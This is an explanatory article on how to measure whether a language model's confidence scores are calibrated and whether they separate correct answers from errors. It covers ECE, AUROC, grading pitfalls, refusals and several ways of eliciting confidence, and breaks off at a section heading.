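# Measuring whether a language model's confidence separates its true claims from its false ones

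## Two questions about confidence: is it accurate on average, and does it pick out the errors?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, generate text that includes some false statements. To help users tell which statements are false, researchers attach a *confidence score* to each answer, a number or ordered label that they treat as a sign of how likely the answer is to be correct. The model may generate the score itself, as a percentage or in words such as "fairly sure". Researchers may also compute it, for instance from the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer, or from how often the model gives the same answer when they repeat the question. The methods for testing these scores come largely from weather forecasting and the psychology of perception and memory, where people compared confidence with the facts long before language models existed.

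The simplest case is a short factual question with one agreed answer. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses the example of which American television station first showed the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect*. An answer that names a station makes a *claim*, a statement that is either true or false, and the answer is correct if the claim is true.

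The person who asked usually cannot tell by reading whether an answer is right, because the wrong station's name looks just as plausible as the right one's. A user who knows that the model gets a quarter of such questions wrong has reason to be wary of every reply, but still doesn't know which ones to look up. Yona and colleagues base their argument on this difference between knowing the average error rate and knowing which answers are wrong. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, add that people rely heavily on hedging words when deciding how far to trust a reply, while models tend not to hedge. They suspect that users without expertise in the subject are most at risk.

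### Calibration and discrimination

A model's confidence is *calibrated* when it matches the share of answers that are correct. For example, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence should be right. In symbols, perfect calibration means that P(correct | confidence = *c*) = *c* for every value *c* that the score takes. Calibration is a property of groups of answers, because a single right or wrong answer can neither confirm nor refute a confidence of 80%. The usual summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

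*Discrimination* is how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones by giving the correct ones higher scores. Only the order of the scores matters. A model that stated 99% whenever it was right and 98% whenever it was wrong would discriminate perfectly, even though 98% is far too high for answers that are always wrong. The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random incorrect one, counting ties as half. Uninformative scores have an AUROC of 0.5, and scores that discriminate perfectly have an AUROC of 1.

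The terms vary between fields. Psychologists often call discrimination "sensitivity" or "resolution". "Reliability" is especially confusing because *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) lists it among the names for discrimination, while forecasters use it to mean calibration.

Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, distinguishes the two properties using two hypothetical models. One, the constant model, reports 90% confidence every time and is right 90% of the time. The other, the varying model, is right 80% of the time and reports 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong.

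Suppose each model answers 1,000 questions. The constant model gets 900 right and 100 wrong, and gives 90% confidence every time. All its answers fall in one bin, where confidence matches accuracy, so the ECE is zero. But the 100 errors have the same score as the 900 correct answers, so the score can't help find them. Every comparison between a correct and an incorrect answer is a tie, which makes the AUROC 0.5.

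The varying model produces 800 correct answers at 95% confidence and 200 wrong ones at 60%. Its average confidence is 88%, eight points above its accuracy. Its ECE is larger, because the answers at 95% are all correct (a gap of 5 points) and the answers at 60% are all wrong (a gap of 60), which gives 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 60 = 16 points. Yet a user who accepts only the answers at 95% gets 800 answers with no errors, and the AUROC is 1. Cacioli concludes that ECE gives the better score to the wrong model.

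The example somewhat favors the varying model, because no real model separates its errors this cleanly. Someone who intends to use every answer unchecked would also do better with the constant model, which gets 100 more of them right. But the example shows that one fault is easier to repair than the other. Anyone with some graded answers can correct the varying model's percentages by replacing 95% with 100% and 60% with 0%. No such rule can fix the constant model, because changing 90% to another number gives all 1,000 answers that same number.

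Calibration still matters when someone has to weigh the harm of a wrong answer against the benefit of a right one. If the harm is nine times the benefit, it makes sense to accept answers above 90% confidence, provided that answers given 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee this. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) argues that some research on scores that come from comparing the meanings of repeated answers has attended to discrimination but neglected calibration.

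### The split in real models

Real confidence scores can behave much like the constant model's. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested small models from the Qwen2.5 family on factual and mathematical questions. For 842 questions, they could compare a model's stated confidence with the agreement among ten answers sampled from it. After recalibration, stated confidence had the lower ECE, 0.033 against 0.068, because it stayed near the base rate, the 28% of all answers that were correct. In nine of the ten pairings of a model with a question set, it never rose above 50%. Agreement among the samples had twice the resolution, which here means the average squared distance between the accuracy at each confidence level and the accuracy overall. Ranking the two scores by ECE alone would therefore put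 stated confidence first, even though it was worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

These models had at most seven billion parameters. Newer systems have improved on both measures, but the two measures still rank them differently. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports how confident models were when they judged whether a portrait was AI-generated. Among the models tested in June 2026, stated confidence exceeded accuracy by as much as 29 points, and the largest gap in confidence between right and wrong answers was 7.8 points. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, and it was 8.5 points more confident when right than when wrong. GPT-5.6 Luna was overconfident by 3.3 points but had the largest gap between right and wrong answers of any model in the study, 12.4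 points.

*System Switch* (2026), a study of small models that make fast decisions, found the same on 600 questions about commands. Among the models without special training for the task, the two best calibrated ranked in the middle by AUROC. Improving one property also doesn't reliably improve the other. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a reward for calibration, and its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise.

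Models differ widely in how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) asked 33 models up to 1,500 multiple-choice exam questions each and had them give a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. AUROC ranged from 0.498, no better than chance, for Gemma 3 1B, a very small Google model, to 0.806 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Yona and colleagues reviewed studies of factual questions and found that most results fell between 0.70 and 0.85.

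Even with those figures, many errors remain mixed in with the correct answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. A user who wanted an error rate of 5% among accepted answers would have to discard 52% of the correct ones. At an AUROC of 0.85, the user would still lose about 28%. These percentages depend on how the simulated scores were spread, since two models with the same AUROC can have their errors at different points in the confidence ranking, but they suggest that filtering out most errors can mean losing many correct answers.

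In an invented example of such a mixture, a model called System A gives 1,000 answers and states its confidence in each at one of four levels.

| Stated confidence | Correct answers | Wrong answers | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 300 | 20 | 320 |
| 90% | 250 | 60 | 310 |
| 70% | 130 | 80 | 210 |
| 50% | 70 | 90 | 160 |
| **Total** | **750** | **250** | **1,000** |

The model's average confidence is about 82% and its accuracy is 75%, so it is overconfident by about seven points. Its confidence is still useful for finding errors. Someone with time to check 160 answers would find 90 errors by checking those at 50% confidence, compared with about 40 by checking 160 at random. The 20 errors at 99% confidence are likely to be missed, because hardly anyone would check those answers.

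### Skill at the task and skill at judging one's own answers

A model's accuracy and the discrimination of its confidence measure different abilities. Psychologists distinguish *type 1* performance, which is how well someone does a task, from *type 2* performance, which is how well their confidence separates their correct responses from their mistakes. A student who fails an exam but can mark exactly which answers were guesses has poor type 1 and excellent type 2 performance. The constant model, by contrast, answers questions more accurately than the varying model but has no type 2 skill.

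Fleming and Lau start by sorting responses into a table with four cells. A correct response is a type 2 hit if confidence is high and a miss if it is low. A wrong response is a false alarm if confidence is high and a correct rejection if it is low. If "high" means 90% or more, System A has 550 hits, 200 misses, 80 false alarms and 170 correct rejections. Raising the threshold to 99% changes all four counts, even though the answers are the same. Researchers therefore prefer measures that take in every possible threshold.

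Type 1 and type 2 performance are distinct but not fully independent. Fleming and Lau give the extreme case of a person who guesses blindly between two options. Half the guesses will be right by luck, and nothing in the person's mind could distinguish them from the wrong ones. In less extreme cases, the same person's confidence tends to separate right answers from wrong ones better on an easy task than on a hard one. A difference in AUROC between two models may therefore partly reflect a difference in their accuracy.

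None of this requires a model to be aware of anything. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli treats type 2 performance as a statistical property of confidence scores and graded answers. Researchers take a similar approach with animals because animals can't report what they were thinking.

### Why police lineups pose the same problem

Researchers have studied this problem in eyewitnesses for longer than in language models. *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* (Wixted and Wells, 2017) describes a typical police lineup, in which a witness looks at photographs of one suspect and at least five *fillers*, who resemble the suspect and whom the police know to be innocent. The witness picks the suspect, picks a filler, or says that the culprit is not there, and then states their confidence. The police do not know whether their suspect is guilty. Experimenters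 do know, because they stage the crime, often on video, and then show the people who watched it a lineup with either the culprit or an innocent person in the culprit's place. *Lineup position affects guessing-based selection but not culprit-presence detection* used the culprits from one video as the innocent suspects for participants who had watched another, so that guilty and innocent suspects did not differ in appearance.

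A court hearing an eyewitness is in the same position as someone reading a model's reply. It has one identification and one expression of confidence, and the average accuracy of witnesses won't settle whether to believe this one. Early researchers measured the correlation between confidence and accuracy, and mostly found values between 0 and 0.2. Courts in several American states came to regard confidence as nearly useless. But in 1996 Juslin, Olsson and Winman showed that the correlation can be low even when calibration is perfect, depending on how witnesses' confidence is distributed. If nearly all witnesses are about 80% sure and about 80% of them are right, their confidence is accurate but, as with the constant model, barely separates the mistaken witnesses from the rest. Wixted and Wells take the 1996 result as a reason to stop using the correlation when advising courts. Eyewitness researchers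 have since argued about which curves to use instead.

The mathematics of signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, carries over to language models with little change. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, cites eyewitness identification and medical diagnosis as precedents for applying it to them. An eyewitness study, however, pools one or a few identifications from each of many people, who may use "certain" for different levels of confidence, while a test of a language model can draw thousands of answers from a single system. This difference matters when reading the curves.

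## Choosing the questions and grading the answers

To compare a model's confidence with its correctness, researchers must first choose the questions and decide which answers count as correct. Mistakes at this stage are easy to overlook because incorrect grades don't make the resulting curve look wrong.

The questions should resemble the ones people will ask in practice, because a model's confidence may be reliable on one kind of question but not on another. For *Decision and System One Models in Rheumatology*, Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues tested several models in October 2026 on 172 questions from Spanish medical examinations and on written descriptions of patients, each with a list of possible diagnoses. One model, Jev, chooses from fixed options and gives a probability for each. When Jev gave its chosen exam answer a probability of at least 90%, it was right 98.5% of the time.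 On the patient descriptions, it was right in 11 of 13 such cases, or 84.6%. Thirteen cases are too few for a precise figure, but a hospital that had tested Jev only on exam questions would not have seen the difference.

The most obvious source of questions is what people already ask language models. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart of error rates, is based on questions people asked ChatGPT. These questions have no answer key, so someone has to check each reply. Exam questions have official answers, but many are public, and the model may have seen them in training.

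### What counts as one answer

A short factual question has one answer and gets one grade. A long reply may contain dozens of claims, and the result can depend on whether researchers grade each claim or the whole reply. When OpenAI did both, o3, a reasoning model from 2025, got 12.7% of claims wrong, slightly fewer than the 12.9% for the older GPT-4o. But 22.0% of o3's replies contained at least one major error, compared with 20.6% of GPT-4o's.

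Each confidence score has to cover the same part of the reply as the grade it is compared with. A single score for a whole reply can't show which of its claims is wrong. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) recommends grading the smallest part that makes sense on its own. In matrix multiplication, that part is one number in the result. Grading digit by digit would give partial credit to −130 when the right number is 135, and grading the whole matrix would give no credit for the correct numbers if any other number was wrong.

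Amit and colleagues tested more than 50 models on tasks whose long answers a program can compute exactly. Confidence separated correct from incorrect lines better than it separated correct from incorrect single items. A model can get a high AUROC over a whole test by having high confidence throughout its easy replies and low confidence throughout its hard ones, but this doesn't help someone find the error in one reply. When Amit and colleagues compared single items only within the same reply, many models had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7.

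Claims in one reply also tend to be right or wrong together. In the same tests, once 15% of the earlier items were wrong, the next item was right only about half the time. A thousand claims from 50 replies therefore carry less information than a thousand answers to separate questions.

Some researchers avoid having to split replies into claims by giving the model ready-made claims to judge as true or false. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) uses this method. It makes grading simple, but it measures the model's confidence in its verdict on someone else's claim rather than in a statement it produced itself.

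### Refusals, hedges and partly right answers

Models sometimes decline to answer, and it isn't obvious what confidence a refusal has. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) told fourteen models to report a confidence of 0 whenever they had given no real answer. The share of refusals followed by a 0 ranged from 6.9% to 79.6%. When they didn't follow the instruction, most models reported 1. Two Claude models mostly reported values such as 0.95, plausibly as confidence in the decision not to answer. Counting these refusals as wrong answers would have produced many highly confident errors.

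*ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test with four options per question, scores every refusal as 25% confidence. But most refusals came from two groups of models on one type of question, and the majority of those were about copyright. In those cases, scoring them at 25% counts a policy on copyrighted text as doubt about the answer.

It is usually better to leave refusals out of the confidence analysis and report how many there were, as *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) proposes. The refusal rate is essential because refusals change which questions are analyzed. If System A declined the 160 questions that it answers at 50% confidence, its accuracy would rise from 75% on all 1,000 questions to 81% on the remaining 840. But its AUROC would fall from 0.76 to 0.71, because the analysis would no longer include many of the errors that were easiest to spot.

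To compare several methods fairly, researchers can use only the questions for which every method produced a valid answer, as in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026). They can also require a best guess after the model declines, as in *I-CALM* (2026), and grade that guess to find out whether the model declined mainly on questions it would have got wrong.

A grader can mark a hedged answer such as "It was probably Canberra" right or wrong, treating "probably" as part of the confidence score. "Canberra or Sydney" doesn't commit to either city, so researchers need to decide how to grade such answers before they see the results. They also need a rule for partly right answers, because calculating an AUROC requires every answer to be labeled correct or incorrect. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025), Santilli, Goliński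 and colleagues told their human graders to accept extra detail unless it contradicted the reference answer, and to reject answers that left out something essential.

### Random grading errors

A grader that is right 95% of the time can still make the measured AUROC much too low when few of the model's answers are wrong. Suppose a model gets 960 of 1,000 questions right and 40 wrong, and the grader misjudges a random 5% of each group. It marks 48 correct answers as wrong and 2 wrong answers as correct. The "wrong" group then contains 86 answers, 48 of them correct. If the model's true AUROC is 0.85, the measured value will be about 0.65.

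The general formula follows from a derivation by Santilli and colleagues. If the grader's mistakes have nothing to do with confidence, then

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (*a* + *b* − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5),

where *a* is the share of answers marked correct that really are correct, and *b* is the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. In the example, *a* is 0.998 but *b* is only 0.44. Amit and colleagues give the case of a test with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers: if 10% of the grades are wrong at random, a perfect AUROC of 1 comes out as 0.90.

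Random grading mistakes therefore pull every measured AUROC toward 0.5. When researchers compare several confidence scores on the same answers, the mistakes should not change the order of the scores, because *a* and *b* are the same for all of them. But the mistakes can distort comparisons between models. With the same 5% of mistakes, a model that gets half its questions right and has a true AUROC of 0.85 would have a measured AUROC of about 0.82, compared with 0.65 for the model that gets 96% right. The more accurate model would seem much worse at flagging its errors, although both have the same true AUROC.

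### How answer length produced a false finding

Mistakes that depend on the kind of answer are more dangerous, as the history of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* shows. In the first two versions of this study, Cacioli tested four small models on trivia questions and reported that the more accurate a model was, the less informative its confidence was, with a rank correlation of −1.00. Mistral was the least accurate and had the most informative confidence, and Gemma-2 was the reverse.

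A program graded the answers, accepting only those that matched an entry on a list of accepted answers exactly or were spelled almost the same. It therefore rejected correct answers written as full sentences, such as "The capital of Australia is Canberra" when the list had only "Canberra". Some models wrote in full sentences much more often than others. Cacioli compared the program's grades with 1,200 human judgments and found that it had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's.

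In the third version, from July 2026, Cacioli added a rule that accepts any answer containing an accepted name as an unbroken run of words. Agreement with the human graders rose from 0.76 to 0.86. In a check on another 630 responses, the rule wrongly accepted 1.4%. Every model's accuracy rose, by 2.7 points for Gemma-2 and by 13.3 for Mistral, which was no longer the least accurate.

The perfect inverse correlation weakened to −0.80 on the trivia questions and was 0.00 on a second set, Natural Questions. With only four models, swapping two neighbors in a perfectly reversed ranking is enough to produce −0.80, so the Natural Questions result is the stronger reason to drop the claim. Mistral's confidence, which had been the most informative of the four, was the least informative on that set. Cacioli now attributes the original pattern largely to a program that penalized the wordiest model.

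Mistral's AUROC on the trivia questions fell from 0.855 to 0.792 after the correction. If the grading mistakes had been random, fixing them should have raised it. The fall suggests that the mistakes were related to confidence and had made confidence look more informative than it was. Of the answers the corrected program still rejects, 18.4% are right, and this share is 2.4 times as high for some models as for others. Cacioli advises against relying on small differences in the new rankings.

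### When the grade and the confidence share a cause

Santilli and colleagues describe how answer length can distort the AUROC. One common confidence score multiplies together the probabilities of all the words in an answer. Each probability is below 1, so longer answers get lower scores. Many automatic graders also penalize length, because they measure how much of an answer's wording overlaps with a short reference answer. A long correct answer then gets both low confidence and a "wrong" grade. This raises the AUROC, even though the confidence was low because of the answer's length and not because of any error. If a grader favored long answers instead, the AUROC would go down.

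To test how much the choice of grader matters, one study graded the same answers in seven ways and compared eight confidence scores under each. The ranking of the scores changed with the grader. Answer length alone did about as well as more sophisticated methods under several of the word-overlap graders, but came last when a language model did the grading.

The grading method can change the AUROC substantially. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a confidence score based on the average probability of the words had an AUROC of 0.852 on one set of Mistral's answers when word overlap determined the grades, and 0.584 when a language model did. Three people also graded 200 of the answers. Their agreement with the language model was 0.72 and with word overlap 0.14, so the lower AUROC is probably closer to the truth. In *The Alignment Tax* (2026), switching from word overlap to a model grader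 raised the share of answers graded correct from 25.9% to 54.6% but the AUROC only from 0.571 to 0.599, so a large change in measured accuracy doesn't always come with a large change in AUROC.

Language models grade answers better than word overlap does, but they have biases too. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that they marked down answers containing phrases of doubt, while human graders did not. If the confidence score comes from those same phrases, this bias will make the score look better than it is. A simple precaution is to remove the hedges and any stated percentage before grading. Using a different model as the grader also helps, since Santilli and colleagues warn that a model used for both jobs may make related mistakes in each.

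### Checking the grader against people

The basic check on automatic grading is to have people grade a sample of the answers without seeing the automatic grades or the confidence scores. For *MIRROR* (2026), a set of tests of how well models judge their own abilities, one researcher checked 420 items with the automatic scores hidden. The researcher disagreed with the automatic label on 42 and reviewed those separately.

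Human graders also make mistakes. When five people graded 600 items for the same project, they all agreed on only 85.5% of them. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that human errors carry over into the estimate of how good the automatic grader is. Running the automatic grader several times cannot replace human labels, because a biased grader can repeat the same mistake every time.

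Invented test cases can also miss practical faults. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), seven model graders each got at least 96.7% of 330 such cases right, but a later audit of the real grading found that some answers had been cut off after 2,000 characters.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to use human labels to correct a model's measured accuracy. The labels give the grader's sensitivity, the share of correct answers it marks correct, and its specificity, the share of wrong answers it marks wrong. Then

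true accuracy = (share marked correct + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If a grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 and marks 80% of answers correct, the true accuracy is about 83%. In one example, it took about 200 human labels to get a margin of error below five points either way.

This formula corrects accuracy but not AUROC, which also depends on whether the grader makes more mistakes at some levels of confidence than at others. To check for this, researchers need human labels for each model, at high and low confidence and for long and short answers. An overall agreement rate would not have exposed the problem in Cacioli's study, because it does not show differences between models.

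### Too few errors

An AUROC compares correct answers with wrong ones, so it is unreliable when a test has very few wrong answers, however many correct ones it has. This is now a practical problem with strong models. On the 172 exam questions in the rheumatology study, GPT-6 Sol made one error and GPT-6 Luna made four. Madrid-García and colleagues had decided to report an AUROC only when there were at least five correct and five wrong answers, so they listed both as "not estimable". Even five wrong answers are few, because each one then accounts for a fifth of the comparisons.

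GPT-6 Sol's one error may not have been an error. The question from the 2011–2012 exam asked for the most effective way to prevent hip fractures. The official answer was physical activity, but GPT-6 Sol and several other models chose bisphosphonates, a group of bone-strengthening drugs. The researchers suggest that the official answer may be out of date. As models improve, mistakes in the answer key make up a growing share of their apparent errors.

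On the exam, GPT-6 Sol gave a probability of at least 90% to 170 of its answers in each language, and all of them were right. This is good evidence that its high-confidence answers to such questions are reliable, but little evidence of how well its confidence would distinguish its rare mistakes from its correct answers. Collecting 50 errors would take about 2,150 questions at GPT-6 Luna's error rate and about 8,600 at GPT-6 Sol's.

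Harder questions make it possible to collect the same number of errors from fewer questions. The patient descriptions mostly concerned rare diseases and conditions that resemble them, and each came with a list of 5 to 18 possible diagnoses. In the 52 cases where the list included the correct diagnosis, GPT-6 Sol made 12 errors and GPT-6 Luna made 19. Their AUROCs were 0.872 and 0.876, but with so few cases the true values could be well above or below these.

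The disadvantage is that the harder set measures something different. Jev's average probability matched its accuracy on the exam but was 16 points too high on the patient descriptions, and its AUROC fell from about 0.91 to 0.74. You couldn't predict how it would do on a clinic's ordinary patients from either set of figures. OpenAI similarly warns in its safety report for GPT-5.6 that the error rates on its tests of disallowed content don't represent normal use. It built those tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, because the earlier tests had become too easy.

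A set of hard questions can also include some with no right answer. In another 18 patient descriptions, the correct diagnosis was missing from the list. Six of the nine model setups still gave at least one of the wrong choices a probability of 90% or more. When the researchers added "None of the above", GPT-6 Sol never chose it in these cases. Such questions are worth including if they will come up in practice, but their results should be reported separately. Otherwise, readers could not tell whether a model's confidence fails on difficult questions or only on those with no right answer.

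## Obtaining a confidence score, and how the method changes the result

Each graded answer also needs a confidence score, and the method used to obtain it can affect the result. In one experiment described below, computing the score differently raised the average AUROC by 0.19 for the same answers and grades.

### The probability of the answer's words

A language model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and it gives every possible next token a probability. Because the product of these probabilities penalizes long answers, researchers often use the average log-probability instead. For an answer of *n* tokens,

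average log-probability = (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n*,

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of token *i* given the question and the tokens before it. Taking the exponential of this average turns it into a score between 0 and 1, without changing the order of the answers. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and the length-adjusted score is 0.71.

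The score takes almost no extra computation, because the model computes these probabilities anyway. But using it requires access to the probabilities. Anyone running an open model on their own computers has that access, while many commercial services return only the text.

A token-probability score measures how likely a particular wording is, which depends on the text before it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested this effect on five open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked the models questions from four collections and had them give a best guess and the probability that it was correct. They then kept the answers and grades fixed and recomputed the probability of each answer's tokens after different prompts. The average AUROC was 0.568 after the bare question, little better than chance, and 0.757 after the prompt that had produced the answer.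 The models' stated probabilities had an AUROC of 0.702, which is better than token probability after the bare question but worse than token probability after the original prompt.

Most of the difference came from the instructions in the prompt. Adding a request for a short answer to the bare question alone brought the AUROC to about 0.72, probably because a chat model tends to answer a bare question with a full sentence, which makes a one-word answer improbable whether it is right or wrong. The average score also differed, at 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt, so accepting only answers that score above 0.5 would have very different effects in the two cases. Kim and Kang recommend setting any threshold under the prompt that people will use.

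For multiple-choice questions, researchers usually take the probability of the letter the model chose as its confidence. Some use this probability as it is, and others first divide it by the total probability of all the valid letters. If "A" has a probability of 0.30 and the other letters share 0.20, the first version gives 0.30 and the second gives 0.60, because half the probability went to tokens that weren't answers. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) compared the expected calibration error (ECE) of both versions for five small models on five sets of questions, with five wordings of each prompt. The resulting ECEs differed by 0.149 on average. In the most extreme case, Mistral-7B's ECE was 0.891 with the first version and 0.066 with the second. Both versions are common, and researchers often report them under the same name.

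### Asking the model whether its answer is true

In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues introduced a method called P(True). Researchers show the model a question and its own answer, and tell it to reply with the single word "True" or "False". They then read off the probability of each word as the next token. In the version that *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses,

confidence = P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)).

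If "True" has a probability of 0.6 and "False" 0.2, the confidence is 0.75. The method needs access to next-token probabilities and one extra call to the model for each answer. Unlike the previous score, this one comes from the model judging the answer as a claim, so a correct answer in unusual wording need not get a low score.

Papers apply this formula in different ways. "True", "true" and "True" with a space before it can be separate tokens. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up the probabilities of these variants, while *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) uses only the most probable variant of each word. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) makes "True" option A and uses the probability of the token "A" as the score, without dividing by the total.

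The AUROC of P(True) varies widely. On questions about data in tables, *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) found that P(True) had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.61 for three models, which is close to chance. For one of them, Gemini, the confidence it stated directly had an AUROC of 0.812. On trivia questions, P(True) can have an AUROC above 0.9, as a comparison later in this section shows.

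The score depends on whose answer the model appears to be judging. The input to a chat model marks which text came from the user and which from the model. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, had six open models rate every option of four-option exam questions, once as the model's own reply and once as part of the user's message. On average, confidence was higher when the option appeared as the model's reply, by 16 points with P(True), 18 with stated percentages and 27 with phrases such as "very high".

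Presenting the answer as the user's also reduced ECE. But three of every four options in this test were wrong, so lowering confidence in every option would tend to improve calibration. A uniform drop would leave the AUROC unchanged. The result is a good reason to attribute answers the same way in every comparison, but it doesn't show that attributing them to the user helps find errors.

The language of the prompt is another choice that researchers seldom report. Yeom and colleagues tested ten open models in English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Hindi. They separately varied the language of the question, the language requested for the answer, and the language of the instruction to judge the answer. They kept each answer the same when they changed the language of the judging instruction, so accuracy couldn't change. Averaged over the other settings, AUROC differed by at most 0.02 between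 the six instruction languages, and ECE by up to 0.04. Individual scores can still change greatly. One correct French answer got a confidence of 1.00 with English or French instructions and less than 0.001 with Chinese or Hindi ones.

On two of the three question sets, AUROC was 0.02 to 0.03 higher when the answer was in the same language as the question or the judging instruction. Calibration did not improve. Only 61% of a sample of answers were in the language the prompt requested, so recording the requested language wasn't enough to establish which language the answer was in.

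### Asking for a number

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. This works with any model that returns text, because it doesn't require access to the model's probabilities. The prompts have changed little in years. *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (2023) asked models for an answer together with a probability between 0 and 100%. Researchers now often ask for the probability in a follow-up message and tell the model to reply with only the number.

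Asking a model to think harder about its confidence doesn't reliably improve the score. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) compared six prompts on three open reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. In mathematics, a plain request for confidence had an AUROC of 0.732, and a prompt telling the model to reflect on its certainty had 0.694. In the humanities, the plain request had 0.700 and the reflection prompt 0.714. The weakest prompt in every subject told the model to reread its working and look for hedging words.

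The confidence a model states is often far too high on hard questions. Karmakar and Chatterjee tested five small models on 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with up to ten options each. The models got between 16% and 29% right. Their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the token probabilities for the same answers. Every model was also overconfident when the prompt asked for a percentage instead of a decimal.

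These small models took a test that was too hard for them, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about the best current systems. On four easier sets of questions, stated confidence was sometimes better calibrated than token probability. Subtracting the gap measured on MMLU-Pro from a model's confidence on other questions would therefore often make that confidence less accurate.

### Round numbers and the choice of scale

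Models asked for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 use few of the numbers, so their scores are less fine-grained than the scale allows. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models for their confidence on about 3,100 exam questions, mathematics problems and questions about common misconceptions. Each model used only 15 to 28 different numbers, and the three it used most made up 78% to 92% of its replies.

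| Model | Most frequent number | Share of replies with that number | Accuracy of those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 36% | 79% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 39% | 76% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 79% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 56% | 71% |

Part of the explanation may be that round numbers are common in the text that models learn from. Dai and Wang looked at the five most probable tokens just before two of the open models wrote their number. On the 0–100 scale, multiples of five held more than 92% of those tokens' combined probability. This is consistent with the models having learned to favor certain numbers, but it doesn't rule out that they also have only a rough signal to report.

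Clustered confidence scores limit the choice of threshold. If 68% of a model's answers have a confidence of 100, a user who can accept only the most reliable half cannot use confidence to choose among those answers. Clustering also produces many ties in the AUROC calculation.

Reasoning models also tend to report high confidence. Wang and colleagues collected ten replies to each training question from three of them, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of the replies gave a confidence below 0.5, and the scores clustered at the top for both right and wrong answers. The clustering persisted when they trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for calibration. This kind of training adjusts a model based on the replies it produces, so it has little effect on scores the model almost never gives. After training, accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one,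 while average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Dai and Wang then changed the confidence scale and measured the result by the ratio of type 2 to type 1 performance, where higher is better. A scale from 0 to 20 gave the highest ratio for all six models and for a seventh added as a check. It raised the ratio from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.74 to 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A scale from 0 to 5 was the worst of the five they tried. Raising the bottom of the 0–100 scale to 60 also lowered the ratio, because the models' replies stayed close to the top. On a scale from 0 to 73, 77% of GPT-5.2's replies were still multiples of five. On a scale from 3 to 38, up to 21% of a model's replies fell clearly outside the permitted range.

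There are two reasons to doubt the advantage of the 0–20 scale. The ratio depends on dividing confidence into "high" and "low" at a single point, so a new scale can change the ratio just by moving a frequently used score across that point. The published figures also contradict each other. On the exam questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 for 66% of its answers, and 83% of those were right, compared with 82% of all its answers. With so many errors tied at the top score, its AUROC could not be above 0.59, even if its other scores separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly. The same calculation gives limits of 0.63 and 0.64 for the other two question sets, but Dai and Wang report an average AUROC of 0.79 for this model. Other work supports the finding that scores cluster, but the advantage of a 0–20 scale still needs to be tested by calculating AUROC directly from the scores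 on each scale.

### Asking before the answer

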